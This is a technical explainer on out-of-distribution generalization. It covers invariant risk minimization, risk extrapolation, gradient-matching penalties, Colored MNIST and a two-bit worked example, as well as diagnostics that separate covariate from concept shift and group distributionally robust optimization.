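# Risk extrapolation and other cross-environment penalties on risks and gradients

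## Learning from several environments to predict in a new one

Domain generalization, or out-of-distribution generalization, is the problem of training a model on data from a few sources, such as hospitals, camera sites, countries or years, so that it also predicts well on sources it was not trained on. For example, *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites detectors of pneumonia and COVID-19 that were trained on chest X-rays from some hospitals and did much worse on X-rays from others. One line of work, which began in 2019, adds a penalty to the training objective when a model behaves differently from one source to another, in the hope that the model will drop cues that hold only in some sources. Risk extrapolation penalizes differences between sources in the model's average loss, and other methods penalize differences in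 the training gradients.

The standard example is a cow on a beach. If most cows in a training set stand on pasture, a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows, and it then misses a cow on sand. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with this case, which goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The network can take this shortcut because a photograph depends on the animal and its surroundings, whereas the label depends only on the animal. A patch of green is also easier to extract from pixels than the outline of a cow, and gradient descent, as Zhang and colleagues explain, tends to learn strong and simple correlations between input and label, whether they come from the animal or the scenery.

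Beery and colleagues measured how much worse an image classifier does in new locations, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained the classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those ten and at nine others. It misclassified 19% of the images from the familiar locations and 41% of those from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the difference. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them grew. Scenery is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, since lighting, viewpoint and camera type also change with the location.

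According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), even larger models such as CLIP, which learn from pairs of images and text, still rely on backgrounds and may recognize a water ouzel by the water around it. The paper also cautions that not every error comes from a shortcut, because a model can attend to the animal and still mistake a jaguar for a cheetah.

### Environments, risks and the worst case

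An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The index $e$ runs over $m$ training environments. For a model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and a loss function $\ell$, the risk in environment $e$ is the expected loss there:

$$R_e(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual training method, minimizes the average loss over all the training data. If every environment has the same amount of data, this average is the mean of the $m$ training risks.

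Pooling the data in this way discards useful information about how each feature's relation to the label varies between environments. Suppose, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's. The link between cows and green is strong in both countries but differs between them, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. An invariant feature, such as shape, has the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration. A spurious feature, such as green pasture, predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. If we shuffle the two countries' photographs together, we can no longer tell from the data which feature is invariant and which is spurious.

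The goal is a low risk in environments that training did not cover, and the usual way to state it is as a worst case over a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible test environments:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}_{\mathcal{F}}(\theta)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{F}}R_e(\theta).$$

The worst-case risk then depends on the choice of $\mathcal{F}$, which cannot contain every distribution. Suppose a two-class classifier errs with probability $r$ in one environment. In a second environment with the same inputs and every label reversed, its error is $1-r$. One of these errors is at least one half, so if $\mathcal{F}$ contains both environments, no classifier does better than chance in the worst case. Every method therefore needs some assumption about the test environments, and the methods differ in which one they make. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the main alternative to the penalties, takes $\mathcal{F}$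 to be all mixtures of the training environments. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues assume that the training environments show the kinds of variation to expect at test time, though the variation at test time may be larger. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention on the inputs, however large, provided that the average label given its direct causes stays the same and the noise in the label stays bounded.

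In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show how much depends on the assumption. They index a family of environments by a parameter $t$ between 0 and 1 and study when a regularity that holds across the training environments holds across the whole family. If the distribution is only assumed to change continuously with $t$, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. In one family they construct, some predictors that are invariant across all environments with $t$ below 1/4 are not invariant across the whole family. If the distribution is an analytic function of $t$, which means roughly that its values over any short interval determine its values everywhere, almost any two distinct environments are enough when inputs and labels take finitely many values. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025)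 similarly reports negative results for an unrestricted set of domains, and learnability from sufficiently many training domains under restrictions such as Gaussian inputs within each class. Nobody can check such conditions for hospitals or countries where a model has yet to be used.

A predictor with low risk in every training environment can still have high risk in a new one. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with two training domains and one target domain. One classifier combines the causes of the label with an unstable feature, and it errs in 1% and 4% of cases in the training domains but 49% in the target. A second uses only the causes and errs in 20% of cases in every domain. A third uses only an effect of the label, a variable that copies the label 90% of the time through a mechanism that is the same in every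 domain. It errs in 3% and 5% of training cases and 4% of target cases. So the relationship between a label and its effect can also be invariant, and a predictor that uses only the causes can be much worse than the best one.

### Invariant risk minimization and the form of its successors

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is where the penalties of this family start. Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it. They minimize the sum of the training risks under one constraint: a single $w$ has to be optimal for $\Phi$ in every training environment at once. For squared error and cross-entropy, this amounts to requiring that the average label for a given value of the features be the same in every environment where that value occurs. A representation that keeps the green of the pasture violates the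 constraint, because green goes with cows at different rates in different countries. Solving the problem exactly means solving an inner optimization for each environment, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. It folds the classifier into $\Phi$, leaves a dummy multiplier $w$ fixed at 1, and minimizes

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

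The gradient is zero when no small rescaling of the model's output would lower the risk in environment $e$. If the output is too confident in one environment and too cautious in another, the penalty is positive. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty adds to the objective.

The later penalties share this layout. With $\Omega$ for whatever the method penalizes, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta).$$

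At $\lambda=0$ the objective is ERM. As $\lambda$ grows, its minimizer has a smaller penalty $\Omega$ but lower training accuracy. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021) point out in *Fishr* that most recent methods differ only in the statistic they match across environments.

MM-REx and V-REx, the two forms of risk extrapolation, compare the risks themselves across environments. A model that relies on the background has a lower loss in environments where the background predicts the label better. Unequal risks can therefore indicate that the model uses a spurious feature, but they also arise when one environment is harder than another.

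IGA, Fish and AND-mask compare the mean gradients of the different environments. Each mean gradient gives the small change in the weights that would most reduce the loss in that environment. If two environments have opposite gradients, a step that lowers the loss in one raises it in the other. IGA penalizes the distance between the mean gradients, and Fish favours a large inner product between them. AND-mask blocks the update of any weight whose gradient differs in sign between environments, without adding a term to the loss.

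Fishr compares the variance of single-example gradients across environments. Two environments can have the same mean gradient even if the gradients vary much more from example to example in one than in the other. Ramé and colleagues object that earlier gradient methods lose this information by averaging over each environment.

Kartik Ahuja and colleagues proposed the information-bottleneck methods IB-IRM and IB-ERM in 2021. Both add a term that limits how much information the representation carries. This term selects among predictors when the training data do not determine a single one, and it does not compare environments.

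### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues also supplied the test on which nearly all of these methods made their first appearance. Colored MNIST starts from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and makes a two-class problem out of it in four steps:

1. Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. The final label is the preliminary one, reversed with probability 0.25.
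3. A colour code copies the final label, reversed with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. The image turns red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but 10% of the time at test, while the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three. This is mostly concept shift, in which the relation between input and label changes, rather than covariate shift, in which only the distribution of inputs changes.

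Because of the noise in step 2, a model that ignores colour cannot exceed 75% accuracy, however well it reads digits. A model could do better in the test environment by reversing the association between colour and label seen in training, but this requires knowledge of the test environment, which domain generalization rules out. If the set $\mathcal{F}$ includes an environment in which colour is assigned by a fair coin toss, 75% is the best worst-case accuracy any model can have.

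Over ten runs with a small fully connected network, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test, far below chance. The best rule based on digit class and colour would average 85% in training, so the network had presumably also fitted the noise in some individual images. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A network given the images without colour, which could not use the shortcut, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. The figures for IRMv1 are too favourable because, as Kamath and colleagues note, its hyperparameters came from a search that took test accuracy into account, while those for ERM were arbitrary.

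### The two-bit example

Kamath and colleagues simplify Colored MNIST to a problem that can be worked out by hand. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input consists of two bits, which also take the values $+1$ or $-1$. The shape bit $X_1$ differs from the label with probability $\alpha$, and the colour bit $X_2$ differs from it with probability $\beta_e$ in environment $e$. Given the label, the two bits are independent. Only $\beta_e$ changes between environments. The values that mirror Colored MNIST are $\alpha=0.25$ everywhere, $\beta_e=0.1$ and $0.2$ in training, and $\beta_e=0.9$ at test.

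Under 0-1 loss, which counts the share of wrong predictions, the risk of a rule is its error rate:

| Rule | Training, β = 0.1 | Training, β = 0.2 | Training mean | Test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the colour bit | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Predict the shape bit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always predict +1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No rule on the two bits has a lower mean training error than the colour rule. When the bits agree, both point to the same label, so the choice between them matters only when they disagree, which happens in 32.5% of the pooled training cases. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of all cases, and the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%, so following colour gives fewer errors. ERM therefore selects colour, with a mean error of 0.15 against 0.25 for shape, and then errs 90% of the time at test. More data from the same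 two environments would not change this choice. ERM does not use the difference between the first two columns, where the colour rule's error rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while the shape rule's stays at 0.25.

The results are similar under a loss that takes confidence into account. With half the squared error as the loss, ERM combines the two bits, but the sign of its prediction still follows colour. Kamath and colleagues compute a test loss of 0.985 for it, which is worse than the 0.5 for a model that always outputs zero. Exact IRM can choose only between the constant zero and a predictor that uses shape alone. It selects the second, which has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. The constraint behind IRMv1 leads to the same predictor here.

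It does not always do so. If the numbers change to $\alpha=0.1$ and training values $\beta_e=0.2$ and $0.25$, shape is the better cue even in training. At $\beta_e=0.9$ the test loss is then 0.18 for exact IRM and 0.28 for ERM, but 0.38 for the predictor that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows, which depends on colour more than the ERM solution does. This happens because zero gradient with respect to a single multiplier is a weaker condition than the full constraint. It admits two additional predictors that use colour, one of which has the lowest training loss of all the candidates. Further training environments do not help as long as their $\beta_e$ stays below 0.28. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST images with these error rates, IRMv1 performed about as well as ERM, so the penalty did less harm than the calculation predicts but still gave no gain.

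## Finding out whether covariate or concept shift separates the environments

IRM helps in the two-bit example because the relation between colour and label changes across environments. If the environments differ in some other way, the same penalty may have no effect. Anyone planning to use one of these penalties should therefore first find out how the environments differ.

### The kinds of shift

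A joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$P_e(X,Y)=P_e(X)\,P_e(Y\mid X)=P_e(Y)\,P_e(X\mid Y),$$

and the usual names for shifts refer to these factors:

- Covariate shift: $P_e(X)$ differs between environments and $P_e(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. One hospital sees older patients than another, but patients with identical records face identical risks.
- Concept shift: $P_e(Y\mid X)$ differs, whatever happens to $P_e(X)$. Patients with identical records face different risks at the two hospitals.
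- Label shift: $P_e(Y)$ differs and $P_e(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. A disease is more common in one place, but it produces the same symptoms everywhere.

Definitions of "covariate shift" vary. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any change in $P(X)$, so under its definition covariate shift can occur together with concept shift.

Label shift normally brings concept shift with it. Suppose 90% of people with a disease have a certain symptom, and 10% of people without the disease have it too. At a clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of those with the symptom have the disease. At a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, only 50% of those with the symptom do. $P(Y\mid X)$ differs between the clinics even though the disease causes the symptom at the same rate in both.

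In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues add a fourth term, interventional shift, for any change in $P(X,Y)$ that results from interventions on the inputs, meaning changes to the mechanisms that produce them. It can contain covariate shift, concept shift or both. In the two-bit example, changing $\beta_e$ is an intervention on the colour bit. As $\beta_e$ goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.9, the label rate stays at one half, but the two bits agree in 70%, 65% and 30% of cases, so $P(X)$ changes. When they agree, the label matches them 96%, 92% and 25% of the time, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes as well.

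It therefore matters which of two assumptions a method makes. The older one is that $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed, which the two-bit example violates. Causal approaches assume only that the mechanism producing $Y$ from its direct causes is fixed. The two assumptions coincide when the inputs include all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects, because interventions on such inputs can produce only covariate shift. If the inputs include an effect of the label, such as the colour bit, $P(Y\mid X)$ can change a lot while the mechanism stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about image classification, where a change in how often hidden factors occur together can shift both $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$, even if images and labels always arise from those factors in the same way.

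A fixed mechanism is of little use if one of the causes is missing from the data. Reddy and colleagues consider a hidden variable $U$ that influences both the inputs and the label. When the distribution of $U$ changes, all the shifts listed above can occur at once, and the one stable relationship, $P(X,Y\mid U)$, is unavailable because $U$ was not recorded. They illustrate this with a simulated regression in which $Y$ rises with $X$ inside every environment, but a model fitted to the pooled data learns that $Y$ falls as $X$ rises. They report that IRM, V-REx and group DRO behave similarly. The environments in this simulation barely overlap, which makes it a hard case.

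### Why IRM has nothing to remove under covariate shift

Under pure covariate shift, the predictor that reports $P(Y\mid X)$ is optimal in every environment at once, since it gives the best possible answer for each input and the environments differ only in how often each input comes up. It therefore satisfies IRM's constraint already. The penalty in IRMv1 vanishes too. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for environment $e$ is

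$$\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_e(X)}\big[(f(x)-\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid x])\,f(x)\big].$$

If $f(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$ in all environments, the bracket is zero for every $x$, so its average is zero under any $P_e(X)$. ERM also has its optimum at $f$, and IRM does not move the solution away from it. The risks can still differ, because one environment may contain more of the hard inputs, so V-REx can penalize $f$.

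This result holds only if the model can represent $P(Y\mid X)$ and its representation keeps every input that matters. A model that is too small has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, and the best tradeoff depends on how often each input occurs. To see why missing inputs matter, suppose 80% of people with a degree and 50% of people without one are employed, in every state. If 40% of people in one state have degrees and 20% in another, the employment rates for otherwise identical people are 62% and 56%, so leaving education out of the inputs turns covariate shift into concept shift.

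### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, divide shifts differently. They assume that some hidden features determine the label in the same way everywhere, and they look at the remaining features $z$. With $p$ and $q$ for the training and test distributions, they put the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two into a set $\mathcal{S}$ and the values that occur in both into a set $\mathcal{T}$. They then define

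$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{S}}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has features that the other environment lacks, such as a drawing style seen only at test time. Correlation shift measures how much the relationship between shared features and the label changes, and the square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either environment. For the colour bit, $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ equals the difference between the two values of $\beta_e$, which is 0.8 when they are 0.1 and 0.9.

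Diversity and correlation shift only partly match the older terms, covariate and concept shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, and correlation shift as a change in a hidden variable that influences both some features and the label. But under the formulas above, a change in how often inputs found in both environments occur is neither diversity nor correlation shift, even though it is a standard example of covariate shift.

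To estimate the two quantities, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict an example's environment from its input and label. This pushes the network to extract features whose joint distribution with the label differs between environments. They estimate the density of those features in each environment with kernel density estimation, which smooths the observed points into a continuous curve. Features for which the product of the two densities is close to zero count towards diversity shift, and the rest count towards correlation shift. The method assumes that each label is equally common in both environments, which the user can arrange by reweighting the examples.

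They checked the estimates on Colored MNIST with a single training environment whose colour parameter was 0.1. For test parameters of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0, and the estimated diversity shift stayed at 0. If their parameter corresponds to $\beta_e$, the exact correlation shifts for colour alone are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the estimates are in the right order but too low, except at 0. When they turned the test digits blue, the estimated diversity shift rose to 0.93. The earth mover's distance and the maximum mean discrepancy, two standard distances between distributions, hardly changed with the correlation between colour and label.

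### A diagnostic procedure

The checks below need only labelled data from the training environments. Each one compares two environments on held-out data, so that overfitting is not mistaken for shift.

The first check is whether the label rates differ between environments. If they do, reweighting the examples to equalize them shows whether the differences in the later checks remain. Unequal rates do not establish label shift, since a covariate shift in a cause of the label also changes how common the label is. Equal rates rule out label shift but not covariate or concept shift, as the two-bit example shows.

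The next step is to train a classifier to predict the environment from $X$ alone, with equally many examples from each environment. Ye and colleagues prove that, in the limit of unlimited data, its accuracy cannot exceed $\tfrac12\int\max\{p(x),q(x)\}\,dx$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of $X$ in the two environments. An accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no covariate shift, though a better classifier might. Accuracy can be high even when the shift doesn't matter for the task. For example, a logo in the corner of every X-ray from one hospital is enough to identify the hospital.

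If the accuracy is close to 100%, the environments share almost no inputs, and concept shift loses its usual meaning. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that the label's conditional distribution is arbitrary at inputs an environment never produces, so any average over such inputs is arbitrary too. When the environment can be identified from the input, a large network can also satisfy IRM's constraint while learning a separate rule for each environment, because no feature value occurs in two environments. To measure concept shift in this case, Chen and Xia match each environment's inputs to nearby inputs in the other, minimizing the total distance plus an entropy term that makes the matching unique, and then compare the label distributions of the matched pairs. The result depends on the chosen distance. A photograph and a sketch of the same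 dog are far apart in pixels, so the distance should probably come from a learned representation, which the theory permits.

If the environment classifier is ideal, adding the label as a second input lowers its log loss by the mutual information $I(Y;E\mid X)$, where $E$ is the environment. Reddy and colleagues use this quantity to measure concept shift. It is zero when $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in both environments.

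The third check is to train one predictor per environment and evaluate each in the others. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the result as relative regret, which is the source model's error on the target divided by the lowest error that any model of the same class reaches there, minus one. Regret near zero suggests that the source model transfers. In the two-bit example, the best classifier in each training environment follows colour, so the regret between them is zero, but the colour rule's regret on the test environment is 800% (an error of 0.90 against an achievable 0.10). The difference between the training environments appears only in the probabilities. When the bits disagree, colour is right 75% of the time at $\beta_e=0.1$ and 57% at $\beta_e=0.2$, so comparing log loss or predicted probabilities is safer than comparing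 accuracy.

Two predictors may also differ because one was trained on few examples of some kind of input, which is a result of covariate shift and limited data. To make this less likely, Liu and colleagues weight both samples towards the inputs that the environments share before fitting the two models. They then fit a shallow decision tree to the size of the difference between the models' predictions. For income prediction in California and Puerto Rico, the tree picked out college-educated people in business and educational jobs.

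The last check compares the residual noise, meaning the errors that remain after the best available prediction. Invariant causal prediction, a 2016 method by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, tests whether the residuals of a linear model have the same distribution in all environments. For a classifier, one can fit a model on one set of features and compare its errors across environments. In the two-bit example, only the shape rule's errors match across the training environments. But even the right features give unequal errors if annotators at one site make more mistakes or if the model underfits one environment.

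The table gives the ideal values of these checks for the two-bit example, calculated from the error rates of the bits.

| Check | β = 0.1 against 0.2 (both training) | β = 0.1 against 0.9 (training and test) |
|---|---|---|
| Label rate | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Best accuracy, environment from X | 52.5% | 70% |
| Best accuracy, environment from X and Y | 55% | 90% |
| Error of the shape rule | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
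| Error of the colour rule | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.90 |
| Rise in the colour rule's error due to Y given X | 0.09 of 0.10 | 0.71 of 0.80 |

The signal between the training environments is faint. An accuracy of 52.5% is only two standard errors above chance with 1,600 held-out examples.

### Splitting a drop in performance

The last row of the table comes from a method that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, call DISDE. It starts from a fixed model that does worse on a target distribution $Q$ than on its training distribution $P$, and it attributes the drop to changes in $X$ and in $Y$ given $X$. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ under each distribution. Comparing them makes sense only where both distributions have data, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$ with density proportional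 to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is high only where both densities are high. The drop is then the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{X\text{ shift, }P\to S}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{Y\mid X\text{ shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{X\text{ shift, }S\to Q}.$$

No sample from $S$ exists, but the environment classifier supplies one by reweighting:

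1. Train a classifier that gives, for each $x$, the probability $\pi(x)$ that it came from $Q$.
2. With samples of equal size, weight each example from $P$ by $\pi(x)$ and each example from $Q$ by $1-\pi(x)$. With unequal samples, correct the weights for the ratio.
3. Compute the model's weighted average loss on each sample, which estimates $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$.
4. Subtract neighbouring terms.

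For the colour rule, going from $\beta_e=0.1$ to $0.9$, the four average errors are 0.10, 0.14, 0.86 and 0.90. The middle step, from 0.14 to 0.86, is due to the change in $Y$ given $X$ and accounts for about 89% of the total increase in error.

Each term suggests a different remedy, and Cai and colleagues tested the remedies on census data in which they had constructed the shift. A model trained on West Virginia data to predict employment, without education as an input, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The decomposition attributed much of the drop to a change in $Y$ given $X$, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or younger and evaluated on the whole population. The term for inputs rare or absent in training was large, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young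 people were overrepresented in training but not the only group, the term for hard but familiar inputs grew, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

Cai and colleagues also decomposed the failure of DANN, a method that trains features from which a second network cannot tell the source from the target. On satellite images taken before 2013 and from 2016 on, DANN did no better than ERM. It reduced the loss due to a shift in the features, but the loss due to a shift in the label given the features grew. The checks are therefore worth repeating on a model's features after training with a penalty.

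The decomposition divides the covariate part between the two $X$ terms somewhat arbitrarily, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. When the inputs barely overlap, the middle term describes a small and perhaps unusual part of the data. An overall average can also hide a subgroup where performance drops much more than elsewhere. To find such subgroups, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first splits the drop in the same two ways, then searches for subgroups above a minimum size and a minimum loss that a domain expert sets in advance.

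Other methods split the change more finely. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) separates mechanisms such as the scanner and the annotation protocol. Each mechanism's contribution depends on the order in which the mechanisms change, so the method uses Shapley values to average over the possible orders. It needs a causal model that lists the mechanisms. *ShapShift* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for relying on such assumptions or for giving only a coarse split, and it explains changes in a model's predictions instead of its loss. In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) tests for a changed mix of customers, then for covariate shift, and attributes whatever is left to concept drift, including any shift that the first two tests miss.

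### What the training environments cannot show

Every check so far compares only environments we already have data from. In the two-bit example, the checks identify the right kind of shift, since most of the colour rule's extra error between the training environments comes from $Y$ given $X$, as it does at test time. But this shift is only an eighth as large as the one at test time. With $\beta_e=0.1$ in both training environments, the environment classifier would have stayed at chance, the residuals would have matched, and colour would have looked as stable as shape, but the colour rule would still have failed at test time.

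One partial safeguard is to hold out each training environment in turn as a mock target and run the decomposition on it. Another is to define more environments from recorded variables such as date, device or region, so that the comparison covers more kinds of variation. Neither reveals a shift that is absent from the data. The best guide to such shifts is which ones have occurred in similar data.

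For tabular data, concept shift appears to dominate. Liu and colleagues used five datasets from the US census and from traffic records, and applied DISDE to 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, more than half of the drop came from $Y$ given $X$ (their introduction puts the share at 80%). They selected the pairs for a large drop, so the figure describes harmful shifts and not all shifts. Their seven main settings show the range:

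| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y given X |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
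| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues had to simulate the age shift because covariate shift was prominent only in the comparison over time. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the revised version of their study, keeps the finding that concept shift is the most prevalent kind on the same number of datasets. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause the concept shift, and Reddy and colleagues report evidence that hidden confounding is common in tabular benchmarks. If so, the invariant feature that a penalty is meant to find may not be in the data, and recording another variable may help more than any penalty.

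Image data differ because a picture usually contains what a person needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives this as the reason shifts in $X$ prevail in computer vision. The measurements by Ye and colleagues are broadly consistent with this explanation. Diversity shift dominates in PACS and OfficeHome, which mix photographs with drawings and other styles, in Terra Incognita, which contains camera-trap pictures, and in Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from several hospitals. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, in a modified version of the CelebA celebrity portraits, and in NICO, which shows animals and vehicles in varying contexts. Ye and colleagues also found a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later collection made in the same way, although the two are hard to tell apart by eye.

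## Training for the worst environment with group distributionally robust optimization

The simplest way to use environment labels is to train for whichever environment the model currently handles worst. Group DRO does this without a penalty and with little extra computation, so it is a sensible baseline to run before any of the penalties. Other researchers had already used it for shifts in label frequencies and data sources before *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to large neural networks.

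### The objective

Group DRO divides the training data into $m$ groups, which may be the environments or some finer division. With $R_g$ for the risk in group $g$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\max_{g}R_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g R_g(\theta),$$

where $\Delta_m$ is the set of non-negative weights that sum to one. The right-hand side is the worst risk over all mixtures of the groups. The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and putting all the weight on that term reaches it. If a model's worst group has a risk of 0.2, its risk is therefore at most 0.2 on any test distribution that mixes the same groups in other proportions. A network of five hospitals could use this guarantee if its future patients will come from the same five hospitals but in an unknown ratio. The objective gives no guarantee for a sixth hospital that differs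 from any mixture of the five.

Older forms of distributionally robust optimization guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data. If that distance is large, the worst case may be a distribution that would never occur, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that the resulting model is too pessimistic. Group distributionally robust optimization guards only against mixtures of the training groups, which are a much smaller set. With two groups, only their proportions can change, however many pixels an image has.

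### The algorithm

An obvious way to train would be to find the worst group at each step and update the model on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues saw instability with an earlier algorithm of this kind. Their own version keeps a running weight $q_g$ for every group and changes the weights gradually. It starts from equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
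2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model with a gradient step scaled by the group's weight, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples. Suppose every batch contains two groups whose losses stay at 0.10 and 0.20, and $\eta_q=1$. The second group's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.525 after one step and to 0.73 after ten. In real training, the extra weight also lowers that group's loss, which slows the rise. The run time is within 5% of ordinary training for the same number of epochs, because computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$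 after $T$ steps, but neural networks have no such guarantee.

For a convex loss, the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. For a non-convex loss, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

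### The choice of groups in the two-bit example

If the groups are the two training environments of the two-bit example, the worst-group error is 0.20 for the colour rule and 0.25 for the shape rule. Group DRO therefore chooses the colour rule and fails at test, as ERM does. No other rule on the two bits has a lower worst-group error, because none can err in fewer than 20% of cases at $\beta_e=0.2$.

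The test environment lies outside the set that group DRO guards against. Any mixture of the two training environments has a colour error rate between 0.1 and 0.2, and reaching the test environment's 0.9 would take weights of −7 and 8. Risk extrapolation starts from affine combinations like this one, which allow negative weights. Group DRO allows only non-negative weights, so it would favour shape over colour only if some training environment had $\beta_e$ above 0.25. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports a similar result on the images of Colored MNIST, where group DRO over the two training environments reached 88.9% accuracy in training and 22.3% at test, compared with 17.1% at test for ERM.

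Defining the groups by label and colour together gives four groups. The table shows one such group's share of each environment and each rule's error rate in that group.

| Group | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.2 | Share at β = 0.9 | Error of the colour rule | Error of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the label (two groups, each) | 45% | 40% | 5% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Colour contradicts the label (two groups, each) | 5% | 10% | 45% | 1 | 0.25 |

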